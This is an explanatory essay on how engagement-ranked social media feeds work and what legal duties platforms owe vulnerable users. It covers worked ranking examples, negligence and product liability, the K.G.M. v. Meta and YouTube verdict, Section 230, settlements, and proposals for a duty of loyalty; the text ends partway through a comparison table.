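# What Recommender Systems Owe Their Users: Duties, Liability and Standards of Care When Ranking for Engagement Harms Vulnerable People

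## How a personalised feed ranks posts, and what a legal duty consists of

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger pool to produce that user's feed. YouTube and TikTok use one to pick the next video, and Instagram, Facebook and X use one to arrange posts. The company running the system must give it a ranking objective, which is a quantity to maximise. On social media this is nearly always some measure of engagement, such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or returning. Engagement is a practical choice because a company can tell within seconds whether a user watched a post, but cannot tell from that post whether the user will be glad of the service next year. Users who keep watching also see more advertisements.

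Ranking this way may harm some people more than others. The usual examples are children, people with eating disorders or depression, and people who struggle to stop using their phones. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million (Fortune, 2026). What a company owes such users depends partly on engineering, because it is hard to blame a company for something it neither chose nor could have changed.

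### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

In 2023, X became the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in any detail, and it has since released newer versions. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version responds when a user opens the main feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user does not follow, which it finds through models of users' interests and past interactions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that this quick, rough selection comes first because scoring every post would take too long.

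A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to take each of a fixed list of actions. The 2025 version predicts 15 actions. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) lists likes, replies, reposts, clicks, video views and time spent on a post, along with the hostile actions of tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. Instagram's list differs in its details and includes, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* (updated in June 2026), how long the user will keep watching short videos after opening one and how likely the user is to turn on the sound. According to Narayanan, nearly all such predictions are based on how similar users engaged with similar posts.

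Before it can sort anything, the system has to turn these probabilities into a single number. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability of an action, and w is the weight the company gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

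As Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the probabilities in this formula are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Its staff can easily change the weights. In 2023, X weighted a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1 and a like at 0.5; the weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. Facebook once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, but cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 after realising that widely shared posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Comments kept their high weight, however, and Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. A company has complete control over its weights but much less over their effects. Outsiders often cannot even see the weights. The 2025 code contains 30 ranking weights,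 but all are set to zero by default and the real values are held elsewhere.

The system sorts the candidates by score, with some corrections. In the 2025 code, for instance, the default settings multiply the score of a reply from an account the user does not follow by 0.5625. Other steps spread out posts by the same author, remove those flagged as spam or gore, and insert advertisements. The system adds whatever the user does next to the record it uses to make its next predictions.

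### A worked example

A hypothetical user is recovering from an eating disorder, and the system has three candidates for the top of her feed: a video about extreme dieting, a clip from a friend's holiday, and a pottery lesson. The company gives a weight of 2 to watching to the end, 1 to a like and 10 to a comment (all numbers in this example are invented).

| | Watch to the end | Like | Comment | "Not interested" |
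|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet video | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Friend's clip | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Pottery lesson | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If we ignore the last column for now, the diet video scores (2 × 0.80) + (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.02) = 1.85. The friend's clip scores 1.70 and the pottery lesson 1.30, so the diet video ranks first. Watching accounts for 1.60 of its 1.85 points. She hardly ever likes such videos, and a system that counted only likes would rank this one last.

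Suppose the company now either halves the weight on watching, from 2 to 1, or keeps that weight and adds the last column, the predicted chance that she will tap "not interested", with a weight of −5.

| | Original weights | Watching cut to 1 | "Not interested" added at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet video | 1.85 (first) | 1.05 (second) | 1.10 (third) |
| Friend's clip | 1.70 (second) | 1.30 (first) | 1.65 (first) |
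| Pottery lesson | 1.30 (third) | 0.80 (third) | 1.20 (second) |

Either change takes the diet video off the top, and the added signal sends it to the bottom. But if she seldom taps the button, because she is absorbed or ashamed or has never noticed it, the predicted chance that she will tap it falls, and once it drops below 4% the diet video returns to first place. Real systems use similar signals. Twitter's 2023 formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and on Instagram, tapping "Not Interested" stops posts from that author and prompts the system to try to demote similar ones. But these signals rely on users to give feedback, and the user in this example is the person least able to give it.

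Suppose the company makes no change and she watches the diet video to the end. The system records this as a success. Tomorrow it may put her chance of finishing a similar video at 0.90 instead of 0.80, which raises the score from 1.85 to 2.05. The gathering step uses the same record, so it also adds more diet videos to the pool. She is then less likely to reach the friend's clip, further down, and the system has fewer chances to record that she would have enjoyed it. In this feedback loop, a reaction to an item leads the system to show more items like it, which produce more reactions.

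Designers can weaken the feedback loop by mixing in unfamiliar material to see how the user responds, and Narayanan notes that TikTok does this more than most. But they cannot easily make deliberate signals as plentiful as passive ones. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos, so a few taps on "not interested" are a small part of the record. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on watching rather than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching. Records of watching also don't show whether a person watched with pleasure or dread, and a study of 715 X users described by Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) suggests that this difference affects what people see.

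### Vulnerability that nobody has identified

A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than most people to be harmed by a given feed. Age is the form of vulnerability companies know best. In August 2026 the New Mexico First Judicial District Court held that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quote a 2020 Meta presentation on adolescent development, which explained that the part of the brain responsible for judgment and foresight matures late, leaving teenagers very vulnerable to the pull of novelty and reward. A 2023 Meta presentation, also in evidence, stated that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms".

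Other people are vulnerable because of a condition, such as an eating disorder, depression or a gambling habit. A diet video of little interest to most viewers may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Almost anyone can be vulnerable for a while, such as after a death or a divorce, when drunk, or in the middle of the night. According to the New Mexico record, Meta's researchers found in 2022 that 7.4% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week were on it at hours likely to displace sleep.

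A company normally asks for a user's age. It does not ask about diagnoses or bereavements, but its feed can still respond to them. Matrix factorisation, a method made famous by a Netflix prediction contest, shows how. The software receives only a table of which users responded to which items. From this it calculates attributes for the items and matching preferences for the users that together approximately reproduce the table. One attribute may correspond to comedy, but the software stores it as an unnamed number. Social media companies now use other methods, suited to billions of posts, which also learn from behaviour. X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and relies on a model that works from the user's engagement history. If some users cannot stop watching weight-loss videos, a pattern that identifies them will improve the predictions, so training will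 tend to find it without any engineer having to label it "eating disorder".

Netflix customers complained that the pictures advertising films seemed to match their own race, and the company replied that it never asks customers their race. Narayanan says both can be true, because viewing habits correlate with race closely enough for a system to infer it. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the New Mexico court that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", referring to adults who seek out children.

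The predictions are still not accurate for individuals. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. Narayanan thinks these systems are powerful in the aggregate, where they match unusual material to the minority who will respond to it. A company in this position might well be able to predict that some users will relapse after a month of diet videos, even though it could not say which ones, and that distinction matters in negligence law.

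### What the law means by a duty

Software cannot owe a legal duty, because it cannot pay damages or comply with a court order. The duty falls on the company that builds or runs it, since people at the company decide what the system is for. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, in which designers and business teams set the goals and then judge the result largely by behaviour they have chosen to measure. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy group. A company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that something else caused it.

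An injured person ordinarily sues in negligence, and has to prove four things:

- *Duty.* The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others.
- *Breach.* The defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of conduct that counts as meeting the duty.
- *Causation.* The breach brought about the harm.
- *Damage.* The claimant suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates, such as an illness.

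The user in the example could struggle to prove any of these. A judge would have to accept that a company owes its users care over the order in which it shows them other people's posts. The user would then have to show that a reasonable company would have ranked posts differently, perhaps by giving less weight to watching or more to signs of distress. The company's ignorance of her illness would not be a full defence, because the test is usually whether a reasonable company would have foreseen this general kind of harm to this general kind of user. Causation may be even harder to prove, because she was ill before she opened the app and might have searched for diet videos if the feed had never offered them. Damage is easy to show if she relapsed and needed treatment, but she probably has no claim if she only lost time.

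The Los Angeles jury worked through a version of this list. The first question on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta was whether the company had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and the next was whether that negligence had been "a substantial factor" in causing harm to the claimant, known as K.G.M. The jury answered yes to both. The questions began with breach because the existence of a duty is a question of law, which the judge decides.

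Someone who owes a duty of loyalty, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put the other person's interests first within the relationship. A company that owes only a duty of care may pursue its own profit as long as it takes reasonable precautions against harm. The law calls a person who owes loyalty a fiduciary, and can make a disloyal one hand over the profit even if the client has lost nothing. In the example, a duty of care would require the company to consider whether a weight of 2 on watching was reasonably safe. If it owed loyalty, it could not choose that weight for the sake of advertising revenue when another would serve the user better, however careful its safety testing had been.

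Judges developed both of these duties case by case. A statutory duty comes from a legislature, which can write down what the company has to do and appoint a regulator to enforce it without waiting for an injury. The leading example is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary, these platforms must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that their services create, including risks to public health and to minors, and the Act names the design of the recommender system as a factor. They must also explain the main ranking parameters in plain language and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for breaches concerning its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers'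 access to data. The case did not concern ranking, but it shows how such a duty operates, because the Commission had to decide whether X had complied and no injured user had to come forward. Since the duty does not depend on an injury, a statute of this kind does not necessarily give the woman in the example any money.

There are four main views of what platforms owe their users. Some people treat the feed as a product whose maker owes reasonable care in its design, as a carmaker does. Edelson makes the same comparison in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, observing that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable. Advocates of a duty of loyalty hold that a company must put users' interests ahead of its own when it ranks posts, because users entrust so much to the platform and can see so little of what it does with what they entrust. Supporters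 of a statutory duty want legislatures to make companies look for risks and reduce them before anyone is hurt, with a regulator supervising them. Opponents of any special duty regard ranking as editorial choice and fear that too much regulation of curation "invites government control over the free flow of information", as the R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* puts it.

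## The view that a feed is a product whose maker owes reasonable care

People who see a feed as a product want courts to apply existing rules to it. A company that designs something for millions of people must take reasonable care over the design and warn of dangers that users are unlikely to notice. No legislature has to act first, and an injured user can win damages.

The argument begins with the platform's ability to prevent the harm. Its engineers choose the weights and features, can test a change on a small share of users before releasing it, and can see the results for everyone. A 13-year-old sees only her own feed and has nothing to compare it with. The company also earns more when she stays longer, so unless it must pay for some of the harm, it has little financial reason to look for it. American carmakers were in a similar position until 1916, when New York's highest court held in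 *MacPherson v. Buick* that a manufacturer owed care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer and whose wheel had collapsed.

Hundreds of young people and their families have sued the owners of Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Several of the features in dispute look like ordinary product design. According to the summary of the complaint in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), TikTok's app covers the clock at the top of an iPhone screen. Deleting a Facebook account requires tapping through about seven pages, then waiting 30 days, during which logging in cancels the request. If these allegations are true, the companies could have designed these features differently without changing any posts.

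### How courts decide that a design is defective

A design defect is a fault in a product's design, so every copy has it. The California Supreme Court set out two tests for design defects in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a claimant can win under either.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. A parent might well expect that an app open to 13-year-olds will not send them notifications at 3 a.m., but hardly anyone has an expectation about how much weight a ranking formula should give to watching. In 1994 the same court restricted the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, so it probably doesn't apply to the formula. Oddly, the test also protects a maker better once everybody knows that its feed is hard to put down, because ordinary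 consumers then expect it to be.

Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits. They consider how likely and serious the harm is, what a safer design would cost and what users would lose by it. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states put the burden on the claimant, who must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost.

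For autoplay, the alternative is the same video player with autoplay off until the user turns it on. For an endless feed, it might be a page that stops after 50 posts and offers a button for more. The user recovering from an eating disorder could propose halving the weight on watching, a change that took the diet video off the top of her feed. The company would answer that this also demotes everything people enjoy without leaving a like or a comment.

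Under strict product liability, jurors judge the design and need not find that anyone was careless, whereas in negligence they judge the company's conduct. For design defects the two usually lead to similar results, because under both jurors ask whether a safer design was worth its cost.

A maker may also have a duty to warn users. In the case brought by K.G.M., a young woman, against Meta and YouTube, the Los Angeles Superior Court divided this duty into five questions. Jurors had to decide whether the company knew, or should have known, that its platform was dangerous to a minor using it in a foreseeable way, and that users would not realise this. They also had to decide whether the company failed to warn adequately, whether a reasonable platform company would have warned, and whether the failure to warn was a substantial factor in the harm.

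Warnings cost little to add, but they do not change the feed. They most help people who can act on them, such as a parent deciding whether to buy a child a phone, and do little for someone who knows she should stop but cannot. For that reason, courts generally do not accept a warning as a substitute for removing a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out.

### The Hand formula applied to autoplay

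In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving a barge unattended in New York harbour. He reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

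Suppose a video app has 1 million teenage users, and its engineers are considering turning autoplay off by default for all of them (all numbers here are invented). Each year 10,000 of these teenagers develop a serious sleep or mood problem, from whatever cause, and each case costs $20,000 in treatment and suffering. Turning autoplay off would cost the company $4 a year in advertising per teenager, and the extra tapping would cause each teenager annoyance valued at $1. The total burden is $5 per teenager.

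If the change prevented 5% of the cases, or 500 a year, it would avoid $10 million of harm, or $10 per teenager, and the company would be careless not to make it. If it prevented only 2%, it would avoid $4 of harm per teenager, and the company could leave autoplay on. The break-even point is 2.5%, or 250 cases a year.

| Assumptions | Burden per teenager | Harm avoided per teenager | Precaution due? |
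|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases prevented | $5.00 | $10.00 | Yes |
| 2% of cases prevented | $5.00 | $4.00 | No |
| 2% prevented, lost advertising not counted | $1.00 | $4.00 | Yes |
| Autoplay off only at night: 1% prevented, a tenth of the burden | $0.50 | $2.00 | Yes |

The company can easily measure how much advertising revenue it would lose without autoplay. It can turn autoplay off for a random half of its teenage users and compare the two groups after a few weeks. The number of illnesses prevented is much harder to measure. In an experiment on a million teenagers, at the break-even point, about 5,000 would fall ill in the half with autoplay and 4,875 in the half without it. Two groups of this size commonly differ by about 100 cases through chance alone, so even an experiment this large could not reliably detect the effect. A platform with 20 million teenage users could detect it, but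 only if it measured their health as well as their viewing.

It is also unclear whether lost advertising revenue should count as a burden. A company will argue that this revenue pays for the service. But if some of it comes from teenagers who watch at 2 a.m. because they cannot stop, counting it would weaken the company's duty to reduce compulsive use as that use became more profitable. An economist might add that advertisers would mostly spend the money elsewhere, so society would lose less than the company.

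The last row of the table shows why the choice of alternative matters so much. Turning autoplay off only at night, when most users are asleep, has little downside and helps the people most at risk. It passes the test even under the pessimistic assumption that made the broader change fail. Meta's own research on late-night Instagram use roughly indicates how many teenagers such a measure might reach.

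### Whether a feed is a product at all

The companies reply that product law covers physical goods such as cars and ladders, and that they provide a service. According to a 2024 Los Angeles Superior Court transcript, counsel for Snap, which owns Snapchat, argued that product liability is concerned with the tangible world and cited a 2023 federal decision that Snapchat is more like a service. The argument goes back to *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using a guidebook. The federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might be one too. Like a book, a feed carries other people's ideas, but it also uses software to control when the next item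 starts playing.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, accepted the companies' argument. In October 2023 she dismissed the product liability claims but let the negligence claim against all the companies go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). Their argument therefore has a limited effect, because negligence applies to careless conduct of any kind, whether the defendant provides a product or a service. The claimant does lose strict liability, and with it the California rule that makes the company prove that its design was worth the risk. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a commentary on California law, argues that the state's courts should extend product liability to social media.

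In November 2023 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, took a different approach and examined the alleged defects one at a time. For each, she asked whether the law allowed liability and whether the defect resembled a feature of a physical product. She rejected as "all or nothing" both the companies' position that the whole complaint should be dismissed and the claimants' position that all of it should proceed.

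The main legal obstacle was Section 230, the 1996 US law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Gonzalez Rogers asked whether a company could fix the defect without changing what it published. Her leading precedent was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Some users believed Snap rewarded people for passing 100 miles per hour, and three young men died in a crash at a higher speed than that, with the filter open on one of their phones. The appeals court let the parents of two of them sue because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted.

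On this reasoning Gonzalez Rogers let design claims proceed over weak parental controls and age checks, obstacles to deleting an account, photo filters that alter a person's appearance, and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time. She compared parental controls to child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. But she held that Section 230 barred design claims over the endless feed and over ranking by predicted engagement, because a company could fix these features only by changing how it publishes. The claimants had alleged that a depressed child who lingers on one video about suicide will receive more and more of them, but under her ruling a user cannot sue in federal court over this feedback loop as a design defect.

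The two judges disagree about the endless feed. Kuhl allowed claims over it, reasoning that a feature that keeps people scrolling can do harm whatever the content. A user's chance of getting such a claim to a jury therefore depends on which of the two California courts hears the case.

### The trial of K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

K.G.M. told the jury that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that as a child she was on social media "all day long", Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that lets both sides see how a jury responds so they can estimate the value of thousands of similar claims.

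Before the trial, the companies asked Kuhl to decide the case without a jury. She refused on 5 November in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). K.G.M. had testified that Instagram's endless scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and an expert witness, Dr Bagot, was ready to explain how these kinds of features could cause such harm. Meta replied that K.G.M. had chosen Instagram because she liked the content. Kuhl thought this might explain why K.G.M. started using Instagram, but there was also evidence that its features affected her continued use.

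The companies also argued that a warning would have made no difference, since neither K.G.M. nor her mother had read the terms of service. K.G.M.'s expert answered that a useful warning has to be large and prominent, not buried in the terms. Her mother had learned of the dangers only from an episode of *60 Minutes*, and testified that had she known earlier she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". A parent's testimony during a lawsuit is not the best evidence of what she would have done years before, but it was enough to leave the question to a jury.

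The trial lasted about a month, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified. K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that the companies had built endless feeds, autoplay and notifications to "hook" young users. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said it was closer to television than to social media, and that she had used it less as she grew older. According to its records, she had watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos, for an average of about a minute a day since the feed launched in 2020. That figure weakens a claim about endless scrolling more than one about autoplay. Both companies also cited the tools they offer for monitoring and limiting use.

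Because of Section 230, jurors had to disregard the content K.G.M. saw. They could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to her, according to the jury instructions quoted in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. They could hold it liable only for harm from the platform's design or operation, and only if the company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing that harm. The negligence did not have to be the sole or main cause.

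On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury found both companies liable for negligent design or operation and for failure to warn. It answered yes to all seven questions about Meta and to the same seven in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The vote was ten to two, and California requires nine votes. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It also found by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than negligence requires, that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That finding allowed it to add $3 million in punitive damages.

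The verdict shows that a jury can find an app's design negligent, but it gives engineers little guidance. Jurors answered a single question about each platform's "design or operation". Kuhl had earlier refused to rule on individual features because California procedure lets a judge dispose only of a whole claim at that stage. So nobody outside the jury knows whether autoplay alone would have been enough for a finding of negligence, or whether Instagram would have avoided one if its feed had an end.

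More importantly, the jury did not judge how posts were ranked. R Street's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists, among K.G.M.'s complaints, recommendation systems that keep selecting material that holds attention, but the jury instructions ruled out liability for recommending. Under those instructions, the user recovering from an eating disorder could complain that the next video started by itself, but not that it was a diet video.

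A feed's design is hard to separate from its content in practice. An endless feed of dull content would hook nobody, and scrolling is compulsive partly because the system is good at predicting what will hold each person. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law-firm publication, reports the defendants' argument that K.G.M. kept watching because of the content and not because of the "scroll mechanism". Kuhl answered that a harm can have more than one substantial cause. That is sound law, but it leaves jurors to estimate the effect of scrolling alone, even though users always encounter it together with content.

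Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to order a new trial or to enter judgment for them despite the verdict. Meta again argued that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. Kuhl refused both companies on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta then appealed, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (July 2026). Calvert expects Section 230 to be a key issue. If the appeal court follows Gonzalez Rogers on the endless feed, much of K.G.M.'s case against Instagram will be in doubt. The failure-to-warn finding might survive, because a company can issue a warning without changing anything it publishes.

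### Cases since the verdict

By early November 2026 no other individual's claim had reached a verdict. The next Los Angeles trial, over a claim by a 15-year-old boy from Florida, was due to begin on 27 July. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with him, and he then dropped his claim against Meta without payment (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). His lawyers cited the overall success of the litigation and his worries about a gruelling trial.

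Jury selection for another trial began on 28 October. K.D.B., an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi, was suing Snap and Meta, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl, was suing Snap. According to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*, their complaints concerned endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, a Snapchat feature that counts the days two friends have kept up an exchange. Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap settled with both claimants on 2 November, while jury selection was still under way.

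School districts have also sued over what they spend on students' mental health. The first district to get close to trial was Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, which has about 1,600 students. It wanted more than $60 million to cover its costs and fund a 15-year mental health programme. It also wanted a court order making the companies reduce addictive features on their platforms. It settled for about $27 million, according to Reuters' *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit* (May 2026). Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance $8 million each, and YouTube's owner Alphabet $2.01 million.

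That is less than half of what the district had asked for, but still nearly $17,000 per student. In *Taken for a Googley Ride*, an analysis for the National Education Policy Center, Boninger (2026) criticises the agreement with Google for entrenching the company's products in the district's schools and releasing it from responsibility for future harms. She advises other districts to refuse such terms. The next school trial is due in February 2027, when Tucson, with about 40,000 students, will seek more than $1.2 billion.

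Settlements compensate some plaintiffs and may push companies towards safer designs by making the old ones expensive, but they do not produce rulings. Companies paid Breathitt while denying the allegations, and no court decided whether any feature was unreasonable. The federal cases brought by state governments are further along. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reported in August that Meta had settled with dozens of states, but that deal left private claims pending.

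### Whether a duty to every user has a limit

In May 2026 Reuters counted more than 3,300 addiction lawsuits in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court there. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board, which Calvert quotes, warned that the K.G.M. verdict risked "opening the floodgates". Billions of people use these platforms and many of them are unhappy, so a company that owed a duty to all of them might seem to be liable for their unhappiness whatever its cause.

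A duty of care can be limited even when it is owed to a large number of users. Carmakers owe care to every driver and pedestrian, but they pay nothing for most road accidents, because the injured person has to show that the design was unreasonable and that it caused the injury. The same requirements apply to a feed. Someone who has a panic attack while watching a pottery lesson will lose, since no reasonable company would have foreseen it, and a wasted evening does not count as damage. Under the Hand formula, a company must take only the precautions that are worth their cost, so a company that has taken them is not negligent even if some users become ill.

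The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, also quoted by Calvert, raises a harder objection. He observes that all media try to keep people's attention, as novels and television series do with cliffhangers. The natural reply is that a recommender system does something close to watching a reader and rewriting the next chapter to suit her, which a novelist cannot do. But K.G.M.'s jurors had to ignore the choice of content, and without it, autoplay on YouTube is hard to distinguish from autoplay on a television streaming service. Supporters of the product view should probably accept that streaming services owe the same duty, though they can still argue that it would require little of a service whose viewers rarely come to harm.

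A stronger objection is that the duty is unpredictable. A carmaker can look up crash-test standards before it builds a car, but a platform learns whether its design was reasonable only years later, from a jury that gives no reasons. A cautious company might remove features that most users like, while a bolder one might change nothing and budget for settlements. Adults also cannot tell whether the duty covers them. The failure-to-warn questions in K.G.M. concerned danger to a minor, so an adult with an eating disorder would have to persuade a court that a reasonable company should have considered the danger to her as well.

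## The view that platforms owe users loyalty

A person who loses an hour of sleep to a feed every night but never falls ill has no claim in negligence. Supporters of a duty of loyalty think the company may still have wronged her. If it could tell that she was struggling and earned money by making it harder for her to stop, it put its interests ahead of hers while holding information she could hardly avoid giving it.

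### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) that the law should treat some digital companies as fiduciaries. He was looking for a way to protect privacy that American courts would not strike down as a restriction on speech. A lawyer may not publish a client's secret, even though a stranger who overhears it may, and few people think this violates the lawyer's freedom of speech. Balkin concludes that a legislature may also restrict what companies do with information that users entrust to them.

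Balkin applied the theory to social media in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018). Companies know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies and cannot see how they operate. People also depend on these services, so they have to trust them. For centuries the law has imposed special duties on those who hold this kind of power over others, such as doctors and lawyers. Balkin accepts that Facebook is neither, and would give it narrower duties. It could still collect data and sell targeted advertising, but it would owe users care, confidentiality and loyalty.

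For a feed, loyalty mainly means that the company may not use people's data to addict or manipulate them. Balkin defines manipulation as influence that preys on a person's emotional vulnerabilities and lack of knowledge, benefits the manipulator or its allies, and leaves the person worse off. Advertisers have always done some of this, but they had to aim at broad groups. A platform can find one person's weak point, try a way to exploit it, and adjust within seconds. Balkin also cites an experiment in which Facebook tried to alter the moods of 700,000 users without telling them. If Facebook had been a fiduciary, it would at least have had to minimise the risk to those users, as a university researcher must.

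### Richards and Hartzog's general duty

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Washington University and Boston University, start from the failure of American privacy law, which mostly lets a company do what it likes once the user has clicked "agree". Their paper *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* proposes a duty that would apply whatever the user had agreed to. Critics asked what that would mean in practice, so *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) sets out a model statute.

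The main rule of the duty of loyalty forbids a company to handle data or design technology in a way that conflicts with the best interests of the people who trust it. A practice conflicts with those interests when it produces "a disproportionate allocation of benefits" in the company's favour, compared with the risk to users. The rule does not require a company to promote its users' welfare in general, so Google would not have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, although a dental health app might. The duty extends only as far as the user has made herself vulnerable by handing over her data and letting the company control what she sees.

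More specific rules, including a ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive design, supplement the general one. Regulators could add others as technology changes.

The draft protects adults as well as children. It counts loneliness, wasted opportunities and "attention theft" (design that exploits cognitive biases to increase engagement) among users' losses. Consent is no defence, just as a shop cannot sell unsafe food to a customer who agrees to eat it. When users' interests conflict, the company should put the most vulnerable group first, according to the proposed legislative findings. This is a bigger demand than the word "loyalty" suggests, because it could mean making a feed less entertaining for most users to protect a minority who cannot stop using it.

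Engagement is not wrong in itself. Richards and Hartzog (2024), in *Against Engagement*, accept that losing oneself in a book, a film or a video game can be good for a person. They object when a company seeks people's time in an unfair, deceptive or abusive way, which they see as a betrayal of trust.

### What loyalty forbids that care allows

Suppose analysts at a video app notice 200,000 adults who, after midnight, keep closing the app and reopening it within a minute. In a survey, most say they wish they had stopped sooner. The company tries ranking videos with more weight on watch time for this group at night. Each person watches an extra 20 minutes on 150 nights a year, or 50 hours in all, and the company earns an extra $10 per person, or $2 million in total (all these numbers are invented). The company looks for an increase in illness and finds none.

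The Hand formula would not require the company to undo the change, because doing so would cost $10 per user and prevent no injury that anyone can prove. Jurors might think the company acted shabbily, but a negligence claim would fail.

Under the model statute, a judge would reason differently:

1. The user has entrusted the company with her data and with the choice of what she sees, so the company owes her loyalty.
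2. She is badly exposed. The company can see each failed attempt to leave, and she cannot see that it has changed a weight in response.
3. The company gains $10. She bears the loss of 50 hours, most of which she would rather have spent asleep, and the statute counts that loss.
4. She accepted the terms of service and reopened the app herself, but neither fact excuses the company.

The change is therefore disloyal. If the court applied the traditional remedy against fiduciaries, it could order the company to hand over the $2 million without calculating how much users' lost sleep was worth.

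The two duties compare as follows for four ranking choices, leaving aside Section 230:

| Ranking choice | Reasonable care | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbing videos for someone with a leaking tap, who sees more advertisements as a result | Allowed | Allowed, because both sides gain |
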